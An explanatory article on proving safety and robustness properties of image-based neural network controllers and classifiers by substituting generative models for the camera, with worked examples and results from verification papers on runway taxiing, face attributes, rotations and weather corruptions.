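# Verifying image-based controllers with generative models in place of the camera

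## Why proofs about camera-based controllers need a model of the images

An image-based controller turns camera images into actions such as a steering angle or a braking force. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants come from training on examples. Tests can show that the controller works in the situations someone thought to try. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the system avoids a bad outcome from every starting point in some range. Researchers have methods that work for controllers that take in a few numbers, such as position and speed. A proof for an image-based controller also needs a description of the set of images the camera may deliver, which nobody can write down, regardless of computing power.

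### The closed loop and what a verifier computes

Take an aircraft that taxis down a runway, the case that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) work through in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Its state s is a pair of numbers: the distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's nose and that line. A camera on the wing delivers an image of the runway, a network turns the image into a steering angle, the aircraft rolls on, and the camera takes its next picture from the new state. This repeated cycle is the closed loop. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of it, up to a change of letters, as

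s′ = D(s, C(P(s, e)))

where P is the camera, C the controller (the whole map from image to action), D the law of motion, and e everything besides the state that affects the picture, such as weather or other objects in view. D is a textbook formula. C is a file of known weights. P is the gap.

A neural network verifier deals with C. It takes a network f and a set X of inputs, and it computes bounds on f(x) that hold for every x in X, even though X contains infinitely many points. The run ends with a proof of the property, a counterexample, or neither. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual competition of these tools, which awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for "unknown", and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. Treating a wrong answer as much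 worse than an unknown is about right, because a false proof defeats the purpose of verification.

The winner of that competition, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation. In its simplest form, the method pushes intervals through the network one operation at a time. For example, if x is in [5, 10] and y is in [20, 30], then 3x + 2y must lie in [55, 90] (Albarghouthi 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, applying the operation to the two ends of the input interval gives the output interval. Each interval includes every value that could occur at that step, so the final one contains all true outputs, and perhaps others. If it is too wide to show whether the property holds, the tool can split the input set and bound each piece separately.

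Proving that the aircraft is safe takes more than analyzing one pass through the network. The verifier starts from a set of states, bounds the actions the controller can take there, computes where those actions lead, and repeats. The states that the closed loop can enter form the reachable set, and the aircraft is safe if this set contains no state off the runway. The exact set generally can't be computed, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, which contains the true set and may be larger. If the over-approximation stays on the runway, so does the true set, and the proof is sound. If it extends off the runway, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may be unable to reach any of the off-runway states. Katz and colleagues therefore divide the state space into a grid of small cells and label each one "safe" or "inconclusive", but never "unsafe". *Action-Guided Reachability for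 Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a "violating" verdict, for cells where the bounds show that every trajectory breaks the property. The over-approximation error also grows over time, since each step starts from the enlarged set computed in the previous step.

### Why a set of pixel values will not do

All these methods need an input set X. For a controller that takes images as input, the two obvious ways to describe X both use pixel values.

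One approach is to take a single photograph and let each pixel vary by at most some small ε. Albarghouthi calls the resulting property, robustness, the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. The allowed changes are tiny. One image benchmark in the 2025 competition uses ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Katz and colleagues object that these sets of allowed images, called noise balls, miss changes of lighting and skid marks on the runway. Enlarging ε does not solve the problem. Suppose the sun comes out and brightens every pixel by a tenth of the full range. A ball that includes the brighter picture needs ε = 0.1, and it then also includes every picture in which some pixels rise by a tenth while others fall by a tenth, in any pattern. The images in the taxiing problem have only 128 pixels, but that still allows 2¹²⁸ patterns (roughly 3 × 10³⁸),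 of which the sunny runway is one. A change of viewpoint requires an even larger ε. When a white line shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edge jump from dark to white, so ε has to approach the full range and the ball includes nearly every possible image.

The other way is to accept that and verify the controller over the whole box of possible pixel values. Such a proof would cover the real camera. But *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats the standard observation that pixels drawn uniformly at random hardly ever form a meaningful image, so nearly all of the box is noise on which nobody expects the controller to work correctly. The box also ignores how the image depends on the aircraft's state. If the camera could show a view from the left edge of the runway while the aircraft was at the right edge, no steering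 rule could be safe.

The images a camera can produce occupy a small part of pixel space, called the image manifold. A manifold is a curved surface, possibly of many dimensions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. Pope and colleagues estimate that ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 150,528 numbers per image, has a dimension between 26 and 43. Such estimates can vary widely with the method used. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each of 64 × 64 pixels. The presumed dimension is three, two for the position of the camera and one for the light, but the estimates ranged from about 3.5 to 25.7. Pope and colleagues themselves call the manifold hypothesis controversial, and *3L-D* (2026), which presents a dataset of low-light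 images, mentions a variant in which different classes of image lie on separate manifolds of different dimensions. Verification needs only the weaker claim that a few dozen numbers or fewer account for most of the variation between runway images.

The surface is curved, though. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. Averaging two runway pictures taken at different headings, for example, produces a double exposure with two faint centrelines. The verifiers that Katz and colleagues describe take convex input sets, which contain the midpoint of any two of their points. A convex set in pixel space that contains all the real images therefore also contains the double exposures. A function that takes a few numbers and returns an image avoids this problem by describing the surface with coordinates.

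### Networks that produce images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns such a function by training two networks against each other. The generator takes a list z of random numbers and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real one from the training data or one from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this probability for real images and lower it for generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise it for generated ones. Only the generator is needed after training. The entries of z are called latent variables, and the set of images the generator can produce has at most as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Pope and colleagues used this limit to check their dimension estimator. They varied 10 of the 128 latent variables of a large GAN, held the rest fixed, and obtained estimates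 of around 10.

A conditional GAN (cGAN) gives the state s to both the generator and the discriminator. The discriminator scores an image together with a state, so a sharp picture of the runway from the wrong angle counts as a fake. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D(G(s, z), s)), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the image is real, not the law of motion. The result is a function G(s, z), in which s is meant to fix the view and z to supply the remaining variation.

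A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together, rather than against each other as in a GAN. The encoder compresses each training image into a mean and a spread for every latent variable, z is drawn at random from those distributions, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution. The decoder then serves as the generator. VAEs tend to produce blurrier images than GANs, but the encoder also provides latent coordinates for any real photograph, which an ordinary GAN does not.

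### Replacing the camera

Katz and colleagues put G(s, z) where the camera P(s, e) stood. Since the generator and the controller are both networks, the chain

C(G(s, z))

is a network as well, and its inputs are the state and the latent variables. A verifier can bound its output for all s in a set S of states and all z in a latent box Z, the range of latent values over which the proof is to hold. The rest of the closed-loop analysis goes through as it does for a controller that receives the state directly.

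In the benchmark list of Kaulen and colleagues, chains that generate an image have far fewer inputs than networks that take a photograph. The taxiing chain has 4 inputs. A chain that generates an image of a car at a given distance and then estimates that distance has 5, with up to 68 million weights. Networks that classify small colour photographs have 3,072 inputs, and the largest photograph classifier on the list has about 150,000. Having few inputs makes splitting practical, but the bounds still have to pass through every pixel between G and C, which Geng and colleagues name as a main source of loose reachable sets.

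A perception surrogate is any model that takes the camera's place in a proof, whether or not it is a trained network. Some researchers model the camera's geometry by hand. According to Geng and colleagues, this works for structured scenes such as runway landing or lane keeping but works poorly elsewhere.

Replacing the camera with a generative model changes what the theorem proves. Cai and colleagues give the example that "the controller recognises every image of a car five metres ahead" has no precise meaning, because nobody can list those images. Replacing them with the images that a given generator produces for five metres makes the claim precise, and a verifier can then settle it. But Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator in the loop does not guarantee safety in the real world. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based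 Neural Feedback Systems*, say that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model is faithful.

### Two pixels by hand

A camera with two pixels is enough to follow the whole calculation. Let s be the distance from the centreline in some convenient unit, and measure brightness from mid-grey, so that it can be negative. The generator and the controller are

G(s, z) = (s + 0.1z, s − 0.1z) and u = −(o₁ + o₂)/2,

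where o₁ and o₂ are the two pixels. The latent variable z makes one pixel brighter and the other darker, like a shadow that falls across half the view. Let s range over [0, 0.2] and z over [−1, 1], and suppose the property to prove is that u never exceeds 0.05.

Interval propagation bounds each pixel separately. Both pixels lie in [−0.1, 0.3], so u lies in [−0.3, 0.1]. The upper end exceeds 0.05, so the result is inconclusive. However, the shadow cancels in the sum o₁ + o₂ = 2s, so u = −s and its true range is [−0.2, 0]. The property therefore holds by a margin of 0.05. Interval propagation cannot prove it because the intervals allow both pixels to be −0.1 at once, which G cannot produce for any s and z in these ranges. The images G can produce fill only half the area of the square that the intervals describe.

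*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls this the dependency problem. The usual remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Albarghouthi presents one such method, zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here s = 0.1 + 0.1a and z = b. The pixels become 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.1b and 0.1 + 0.1a − 0.1b. The b terms cancel when the controller adds them, leaving u = −0.1 − 0.1a, whose range is exactly [−0.2, 0]. In a real network, the ReLUs make the result inexact, but the formulas still keep much of the dependence.

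The same loss can occur one stage later. If the law of motion is s′ = s + u, every state in the example moves to 0, because u = −s. An analysis that bounds s and u separately can conclude only that s′ lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. Cai and colleagues attribute part of the over-approximation in the earlier taxiing analysis to this kind of separate treatment of state and action.

### Two ways for the generator to be wrong

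Even a perfect verifier cannot show that the generator G produces the right images. G may miss images that the camera would produce. Recall measures this as the share of real images that lie within a stated distance of some generated image. The definition allows for a distance because, as Katz and colleagues note, a generator will hardly ever reproduce a photograph exactly. G may also produce images that no camera would. Precision measures this as the share of generated images that a camera could have produced.

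If G has low recall, the guarantee may not hold for the real camera. For example, glare might sometimes raise both pixels of the real two-pixel camera by 0.1. At s = 0.2, the camera may then produce (0.3, 0.3), which G doesn't produce for any s in [0, 0.2]. The controller responds with −0.3, which is outside the proven range. The theorem remains true but doesn't cover that image. Training can also cause such gaps. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained drew the runway only as it looks between the dashes of the centreline, a common failure of GANs known as mode collapse.

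Low precision, meaning that the model generates images the camera cannot produce, can make counterexamples spurious. If the controller is changed to use only the first pixel, u = −o₁, a verifier will correctly report a violation, because s = 0 and z = −1 give the image (−0.1, 0.1) and the action 0.1. But if the two pixels of the real camera never differ by more than 0.1, only values of z between −0.5 and 0.5 correspond to real pictures. The largest real action at s = 0 is then 0.05, and the reported failure is spurious. Impossible images do not invalidate a proof. They are additional cases that the verifier had to cover, like the additional states in an over-approximated reachable set, but they make true properties harder to prove.

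Geng and colleagues argue that when latent variables have no physical meaning, the latent box must be wide, which makes the set of generated images far larger than the set the camera delivers. Narrowing the box removes unrealistic images but may also remove real ones. Katz and colleagues narrowed theirs from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding that values near the edge often produced images with artifacts, and they report no significant loss of recall.

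## Certifying a classifier along paths between generated faces

The year before the aircraft taxiing proof appeared, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, put a generator in front of a simpler kind of network, a classifier that labels pictures of faces with attributes such as "bald" or "young". Their input set is the straight line between two latent points, each of which has one value for each latent variable. An encoder produces one point from a photograph of a head and the other from the photograph's mirror image. Decoding the points along the line gives pictures in which the head gradually turns from one side to the other. Baldness doesn't depend on which way a head faces, so a good baldness detector should give the same answer along the whole line. Mirman and colleagues wrote a program, ApproxLine, that can prove this for all the infinitely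 many points on the line.

The generator maps a line in latent space to a curve in pixel space. Any convex set containing that curve also contains overlays of the images on it, in this case a head facing both ways at once. ApproxLine excludes these overlays from the proof by following the curve itself.

### Following a line through the network

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with ReLUs. A weighted sum maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so the program only has to compute where the two endpoints go. A ReLU bends a segment only where its input changes sign, and the program cuts the segment there. The result is a chain of straight pieces that describes the output exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur had published this method in 2019 under the name ExactLine.

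Mirman and colleagues give an example with two pixels. Suppose the decoder has turned the latent line into a chain of four pieces with corners at (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). A ReLU layer then replaces negative coordinates with zero. The pieces from (1, 2) to (−1, 3) and from (−1, 3.5) to (1, 4.5) both cross zero in the first coordinate, so the program cuts each in half, making six pieces in total.

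Six pieces are easy to store, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. Along a straight piece, the input to each ReLU changes sign at most once, so a layer of N ReLUs cuts the piece into at most N + 1 parts. The next layer can cut each part again, so the limit after L layers is (N + 1)ᴸ. This growth is not a serious concern for classifiers on their own, but decoders bend the line much more, and better decoders bend it into more pieces.

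ApproxLine therefore gives up some exactness by replacing short neighbouring pieces with the smallest box that contains them, then pushing the box through the remaining layers by interval propagation. In the example, it merges the first five of the six pieces into a box with opposite corners at (0, 2) and (1, 4.5), and keeps the long last piece as it is. Boxes never split, so this part of the curve adds no more pieces. If ApproxLine never merges anything, it is the same as ExactLine. If it puts the whole latent line into a box at the start, it is plain interval propagation, which is fast but usually proves nothing.

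The main challenge is choosing which pieces to merge. Before each convolutional layer (one that applies the same small filters all over the image), the program goes through every chain with more than 1,000 corners. It adds consecutive pieces to a box until it has covered a fraction 1/k of the corners or reaches a piece longer than the p-th percentile of all lengths. It then skips a piece and starts the next box. In the main experiment on faces, p was 2% and k was 100, so each pass merged only the shortest pieces. When the graphics card ran out of memory, the program restarted with coarser settings.

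### From yes-or-no proofs to bounds on a probability

A network N is robust for a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Here X is the latent line, N is the decoder followed by the detector, and Y contains the outputs in which the attribute's score keeps its sign.

This definition is strict. If the label changes on a tiny stretch of the line, the network is not robust, and the verdict gives no hint of how small the stretch was. Mirman and colleagues therefore also define a robustness probability,

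Pr[N(x) ∈ Y], with x drawn from a distribution on X,

and compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u that provably enclose it. With a uniform distribution on the latent line, the probability is just the share of the line on which the label is right.

To get the bounds, the program gives every piece a weight, equal to the share of the latent line that the piece came from. When it cuts a piece, it divides the weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts. This is correct because the network acts linearly along each piece. When it merges pieces into a box, it adds up their weights. It then no longer knows where in the box the points are, but every point from the merged pieces is still somewhere inside, so the total weight is right. At the output, a box that lies wholly inside Y counts towards both bounds, and a box that only partly overlaps Y counts towards the upper bound alone. The program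 can cut the exact pieces at the boundary of Y and count them precisely. If e is the weight of the exact pieces inside Y, then

l = e + (total weight of the boxes wholly inside Y),
u = e + (total weight of the boxes that overlap Y at all).

In the two-pixel example, the original pieces had weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The box has weight 0.6 and the remaining piece 0.4. After the final weighted sum, the whole box gives the correct label, so at least 60% of the line does. The remaining piece crosses the decision boundary, and cutting it there gives its exact contribution, so merging loses no precision here. If the box had crossed the boundary, the gap between l and u would have been 0.6. A good merging rule therefore keeps boxes small and their weights low.

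### The results on faces

The faces were 64 × 64 pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Mirman and colleagues trained two kinds of autoencoder, VAE and CycleAE, each with 32 or 64 latent variables. CycleAE's training borrows from GANs. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector 24,676.

The main speed test used 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person with the same attributes. The task was to bound the average share of the line on which the detector's labels matched its labels at the starting end. Every method had 60 seconds per problem, and a method that ran out of time or memory received the trivial bounds 0 and 1. ApproxLine needed less than 30 seconds on average, and the gap between its bounds averaged less than 0.002. The exact method often exhausted the graphics card's 12 GB of memory, and a fast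 variant of zonotopes took the least time but did not prove anything.

Random sampling also did badly, partly because of the rules of the comparison. The samplers had to reach a gap of 0.002 with 99.99% confidence, which takes about 3.8 million decoded images by the normal approximation when an attribute's probability is near one half. Many users would accept a wider gap or wait longer than a minute. ApproxLine has a clearer advantage when the goal is to show that a label never changes on the line, which no number of samples can establish.

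More precise zonotope methods needed more memory than the GPU had when run on the face networks, so Mirman and colleagues compared them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digit decoder's listed layers total 14,512 neurons, about a fifth as many as the face decoder has. Even on this smaller network, the zonotope methods proved none of the 100 properties. The exact method proved all of them but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. At this scale, then, the proofs depended on following the curve, and merging only saved time.

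In the head-turning test, which used a single face, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay correct along the entire path. In every case where the proof failed, the label was in fact wrong somewhere on the path. The gaps between the probability bounds were below 0.000003. Another test added a mustache to one face by moving along the direction in latent space that separates faces with mustaches from faces without. ApproxLine proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along this path. "No beard" changed, and the share of the path where it held was between 83.522% and 83.528%.

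These numbers are precise, but they apply only to the images the decoder generates along the path. The detector may mistake some mustaches for beards, or the decoder may draw stubble along with the mustache, and the bound is consistent with either. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the method to check a detector against a trusted generator, a generator against a trusted detector, or the two for mutual consistency. The path also begins at the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph, which differs slightly from the original. The 83.5% is a share of a line in latent space, and nothing in the autoencoder's training makes equal steps along that line add equal amounts of mustache.

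The conference version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renames the program GenProve and also mentions changes of age and hair colour.

### Retraining the generator to keep the path in order

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object that a line between two latent points may not show the change the user had in mind. A path between two orientations of a face may change the person's gender on the way. A path from an image to the same image rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. And to verify what happens when a lying dog stands up, one would need a second photograph of that dog, standing. (Images in the middle of such a path can also look unnatural, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) illustrates for the generator StyleGAN2.)

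GCERT, a program by Yuan and colleagues, starts from one latent point z and moves in a fixed direction, up to a chosen distance. To find the possible directions, it computes the derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent variable at z, then uses a matrix factorisation to turn them into a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction that alters the image should correspond to a single visible change, such as closing the eyes, a requirement the paper calls independence. However, the derivatives describe only small steps from z, and the certified line may be long, so independence needs to be checked further along the line.

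Their other requirement is continuity. For any two latent points z and z′,

(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ m(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′),

where d is the ordinary distance in latent space, m measures how much the content of the two images differs, and C is a constant. The inequality on the right forbids jumps, because a small latent step can change the image only a little. Every ReLU generator satisfies it for some C, so what matters is that C is small. The inequality on the left is more demanding. It forbids two different latent points from giving the same image.

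Together with independence, this puts the images in order. Suppose rotation is the only thing that changes along the line. If the angle went from 0° to 90° and back to 30°, it would pass through 60° twice, and two latent points would give the same image. The left-hand inequality excludes this, so the angle must increase from 0° to 30° without reversing, and the line contains all the rotations in that range and no others. If some other feature also changes, the two images at 60° may differ, and the argument fails.

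To obtain continuity, Yuan and colleagues continue the generator's training with an additional penalty. At each step they draw two latent points z₀ and z₁ and a number λ between 0 and 1, and penalise the size of

λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀)).

(The printed formula has a minus sign in place of the plus, but then the penalty would not be zero at λ = 0.) The generator thus learns to make the image at a fraction λ along the latent line lie about a fraction λ of the way between the two end images. But the penalty alone is smallest when that image is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the end images, which is the double exposure again. Training also keeps the original objective, which has to counteract this blending.

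Yuan and colleagues estimated C from 10,000 inputs per dataset and found values from 2 for digits to 5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also sampled 10,000 points between pairs of generated images that differed by a shift, rotation, scaling or shear, and all of them lay in the intended range. The claim that the line contains exactly the intended images rests on this sampling, which is good evidence but cannot prove a bound for every latent point. The right-hand inequality can sometimes be proved. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) compute guaranteed upper limits on how fast a generator's output can change, for networks of moderate size.

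If the line contains exactly the intended images, a complete verifier can either prove the property or find a real change of label. Yuan and colleagues replaced the curved function in the generator's last layer with a pair of ReLUs so that ExactLine could follow the line without approximation. The computation required grows polynomially with the network's width when the depth is fixed, whereas for complete verification over a whole region it can grow exponentially.

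On 100 handwritten digits, a classifier with three fully connected layers kept its label up to a rotation of 41.1° on average. A six-layer network with convolutions reached 72.3°, and 90.0° after training on randomly shifted and rotated digits. Each proof took less than four seconds. Yuan and colleagues also compared GCERT with DeepG, an earlier tool that computes pixel bounds from the formula for a rotation, on images of rotated digits. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the average gap between a pixel's bounds was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCERT. GCERT's bounds may be narrower because they miss some real rotations. They contain the rotations that the generator draws, while DeepG's contain every true rotation of the digit.

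Faces have no formula, so there the generator has no competitor. For a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, GCERT and GenProve together gave these bounds on the share of the path that leaves the decision unchanged, averaged over 100 pairs:

| Change to one of the two faces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation of the head | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
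| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The ranking is believable because face recognition relies heavily on the eyes, but the gaps are far wider than the 0.002 in the 2020 experiments. For dashcam images of 256 × 128 pixels, Yuan and colleagues used a faster, incomplete verifier. It proved that a steering network keeps its decision for 96.2% of the images in light artificial fog and for 61.7% in heavy fog. The remaining images may be real failures or cases the verifier was unable to decide.

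GCERT can certify only changes that occur in its generator's training data, and a person has to look at the images to learn what each direction changes. It found about 35 directions for faces of 256 × 256 pixels, which were too large for the verifiers of the time, and between two and four for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Regions instead of lines, and certificates without a generator

A proof along a single line covers very little of a 32-dimensional latent space. If the line only turns the head, for example, the proof does not show what the classifier does when the hair changes colour as well. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) attaches an invertible encoder to the network under test in order to verify it over latent sets that represent changes of pose, viewpoint and occlusion.

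More recently, *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) describes how to define a region for verification that isn't tied to any single image. Its generator is a flow, an invertible network that maps latent points to images one to one. The flow is piecewise linear and stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most probable region of latent space, which a few linear inequalities describe, maps exactly onto the most probable region of the learned image distribution. A user can then ask for a proof over, say, the most likely 90% of handwritten zeros.

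The experiments fall well short of this. Because the verification tool behaved erratically, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested only a small box containing less than 1% of the intended set. A single 3.7-second run proved that a two-layer classifier tolerates tiny pixel changes throughout that box, and proving the same for 160 to 170 single images separately took about as long. Their statistical checks also suggest that the full region would include some images unlike any real zero. And an invertible network needs one latent variable per pixel, 784 in this case, so it loses the small input space that made generators attractive.

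A statistical guarantee can also cover all directions at once. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to latent points instead of pixels. This method adds random noise to an input many times and takes the classifier's most common label. It gives a radius around one latent point within which the smoothed classifier keeps its label in every direction. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it is based on samples.

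Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, keep the path and drop the generator. Their method is for models such as CLIP, which turn images and texts into vectors of length one and label an image with the text whose vector is closest. Two prompts, for instance "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", span a plane. Rotating the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane by an angle φ makes the picture, in the model's terms, more triangular. The difference between the scores of any two labels then has the form

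A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

and solving for its zeros gives every angle at which the label can change. In the example, the gyoza becomes a samosa 77% of the way along.

This is exact and quick, and it needs no training data for each new kind of change. But the path starts from the image encoder's output, so the proof doesn't cover how the encoder would process a picture of a more triangular dumpling. To check whether the paths match visible changes, Yang and colleagues compared them with paths fitted through series of pictures. When a reference image marked the end of the path, the match was usually better than that of a straight blend between two images, and never worse. With text alone it was sometimes slightly worse, for example for the backgrounds of aircraft photographs. For the real photographs, the test is not fully independent, because the same kind of model had put them in order.

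Unlike the classifiers in these studies, a network that steers an aircraft affects the next image it receives. A proof about this closed loop needs the range of steering angles over a whole cell of the state grid. The taxiing state has two components, so even with the latent variables fixed, a cell is a rectangle, and a line through it leaves nearly all of its states unchecked. Exact splitting is also harder over a rectangle, because a ReLU cuts it along a line segment rather than at a single point, leaving polygons of many shapes that the verifier has to track or enclose.

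## Variational autoencoders for weather changes and steering

Nobody has a formula for what real fog or snow does to a photograph, and a single line through latent space covers only one way the weather can change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, therefore learned the whole set of changes from examples. They trained a generator on pairs of images, each a clean picture x and a changed version x̃ of the same scene. From any clean picture x, the trained generator can make many changed versions, which together form the perturbation set S(x). This set is meant to contain the pictures that count as equivalent to x.

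### Learning a set of changes from image pairs

The generator is the decoder of a conditional VAE, in which every network also receives the clean picture. The encoder takes x and x̃. A further network, the prior network, takes x alone and outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each latent variable, which replace the fixed standard normal distribution of an ordinary VAE. The decoder g rebuilds x̃ from x and a latent point. The usual VAE penalty now applies to the gap between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. The penalty matters later, when there is no x̃ to encode. It keeps the latent points of real changes in a region that the prior network can predict from x. The perturbation set is

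S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ R },

so u is a latent point measured from the prior's mean in units of its spread. To choose the radius R, Wong and Kolter encode a collection of held-out pairs and take the largest distance they find.

For every real pair, a good set should contain an image close to x̃. Wong and Kolter call this the necessary subset property, and it amounts to recall on pairs. Their second condition, sufficient likelihood, is that random draws from the set land near x̃ with reasonable probability. It matters more for producing training data than for proofs.

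Their first theorem connects the necessary subset property to the training objective. Take a pair for which the decoder's squared error, averaged over the encoder's distribution, is D, and for which the penalty is K/2. Pick a share 1 − α, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds this share of a standard normal distribution. Then some u with

‖u‖ ≤ B·r + √K

gives an image whose squared distance from x̃ is at most D/(1 − α). The constant B approaches 1 as K goes to zero. To see why, consider the ball that holds a share 1 − α of the encoder's distribution. If the error exceeded D/(1 − α) everywhere in that ball, its average would exceed D, so at least one point in the ball must do better. A small penalty means that the encoder's distribution nearly coincides with the prior network's, so this point cannot be far from the prior's mean. With α = 1/2, for example, the set contains an image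 with at most twice the average error.

The theorem applies to each pair separately, so it gives no guarantee for a kind of snowfall that is missing from the data, where D may be large. A second theorem bounds the average error of random draws, but with a factor that grows exponentially with K and r. Neither theorem limits how bad the worst image in S(x) can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that has a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the function's average goes to zero and its maximum goes to infinity. So even a well-trained decoder could produce nonsense somewhere in the ball. Wong and Kolter accept this because, for studying attacks, they would rather have a set that is too large than too small.

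They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, frost and several kinds of blur, all at the highest severity. On test pairs, the mean squared difference per pixel between x̃ and the closest image found in the set was 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random draw. A second dataset has about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 real lighting conditions. The average error of the closest image there was 0.006. Because these are averages, individual pairs may be much worse.

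To compute certificates, Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to latent points, with 10,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. With their best noise level, they certified 39.4% of the test pictures at a radius of 3.9, the median distance of the corruptions from the prior's mean, and none at 10.2, the 75th percentile. They suspect that the smoothing procedure limits these results, because the noise it needs reaches almost to the edge of the learned set.

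The radius also determines which corruptions a certificate covers. A ball of radius 5 contains all examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost and snow. So at the radii where Wong and Kolter report any certified pictures, the guarantees cover blur and compression but not weather. In the lighting task, the network had to label every pixel with its material. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes, and 12.4% were certifiably correct at the median radius.

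### Tightening the bounds on sigmoid layers

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) kept this kind of set but replaced the sampling with a deterministic proof. For a given picture x, the prior network's outputs are constants, so the only remaining inputs are the latent variables, of which the experiments used eight. The proof must show that the label stays correct for every u up to some radius R.

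The difficulty lies in the decoder's last layer. Image generators usually end with an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid,

ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ),

which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The decoder has one sigmoid for each pixel value, which makes 784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph. A verifier can handle a ReLU exactly by treating its two straight halves as separate cases. Any piece of a sigmoid is still curved, so case splits never make it exact, and verifiers enclose it between straight lines instead.

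Suppose v lies in [−2, 2], so that the pixel value lies between 0.12 and 0.88. One valid enclosure uses two parallel lines through the ends of the curve, each with the curve's slope there, about 0.105. At v = 0 the sigmoid equals 0.5, but the lines allow anything from 0.33 to 0.67. When hundreds of pixels can all be off by this much in the least favourable direction, the verifier may report a failure that no latent point produces. Earlier tools drew the lines once, so extra computing time did not help if the proof failed because of them.

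Wu and colleagues tighten the straight-line bounds on the sigmoid only where a failed proof shows that they are too loose, an approach known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The verifier first tries to prove the property with the initial bounds. If it finds a counterexample, the program checks each pixel value in it against the true sigmoid. If they all match, the failure is real, at least for the generator. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program adds bounds that exclude it.

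In the example, the counterexample might combine v = 0 with a pixel value of 0.35. The program then adds a lower bound made of two segments that meet on the curve at (0, 0.5):

0.5 + 0.25v for v ≤ 0, and 0.5 + 0.19v for v > 0.

Both segments stay below the sigmoid over the whole interval, so the enclosure remains valid, and they rule out 0.35 at v = 0. The corner gives the verifier another case to split, which slows it down. The program therefore adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. When Wu and colleagues instead gave every sigmoid finer bounds from the start, the verifier certified smaller radii.

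To measure the gain, they raised R in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or ran out of its 20 minutes, and averaged the largest certified R over 100 test pictures. For the first pair of networks on each dataset, the results were:

| Change to the picture | Straight-line bounds only | With case splits on the ReLUs | With refinement of the sigmoids as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear of handwritten digits | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
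| Fog on CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

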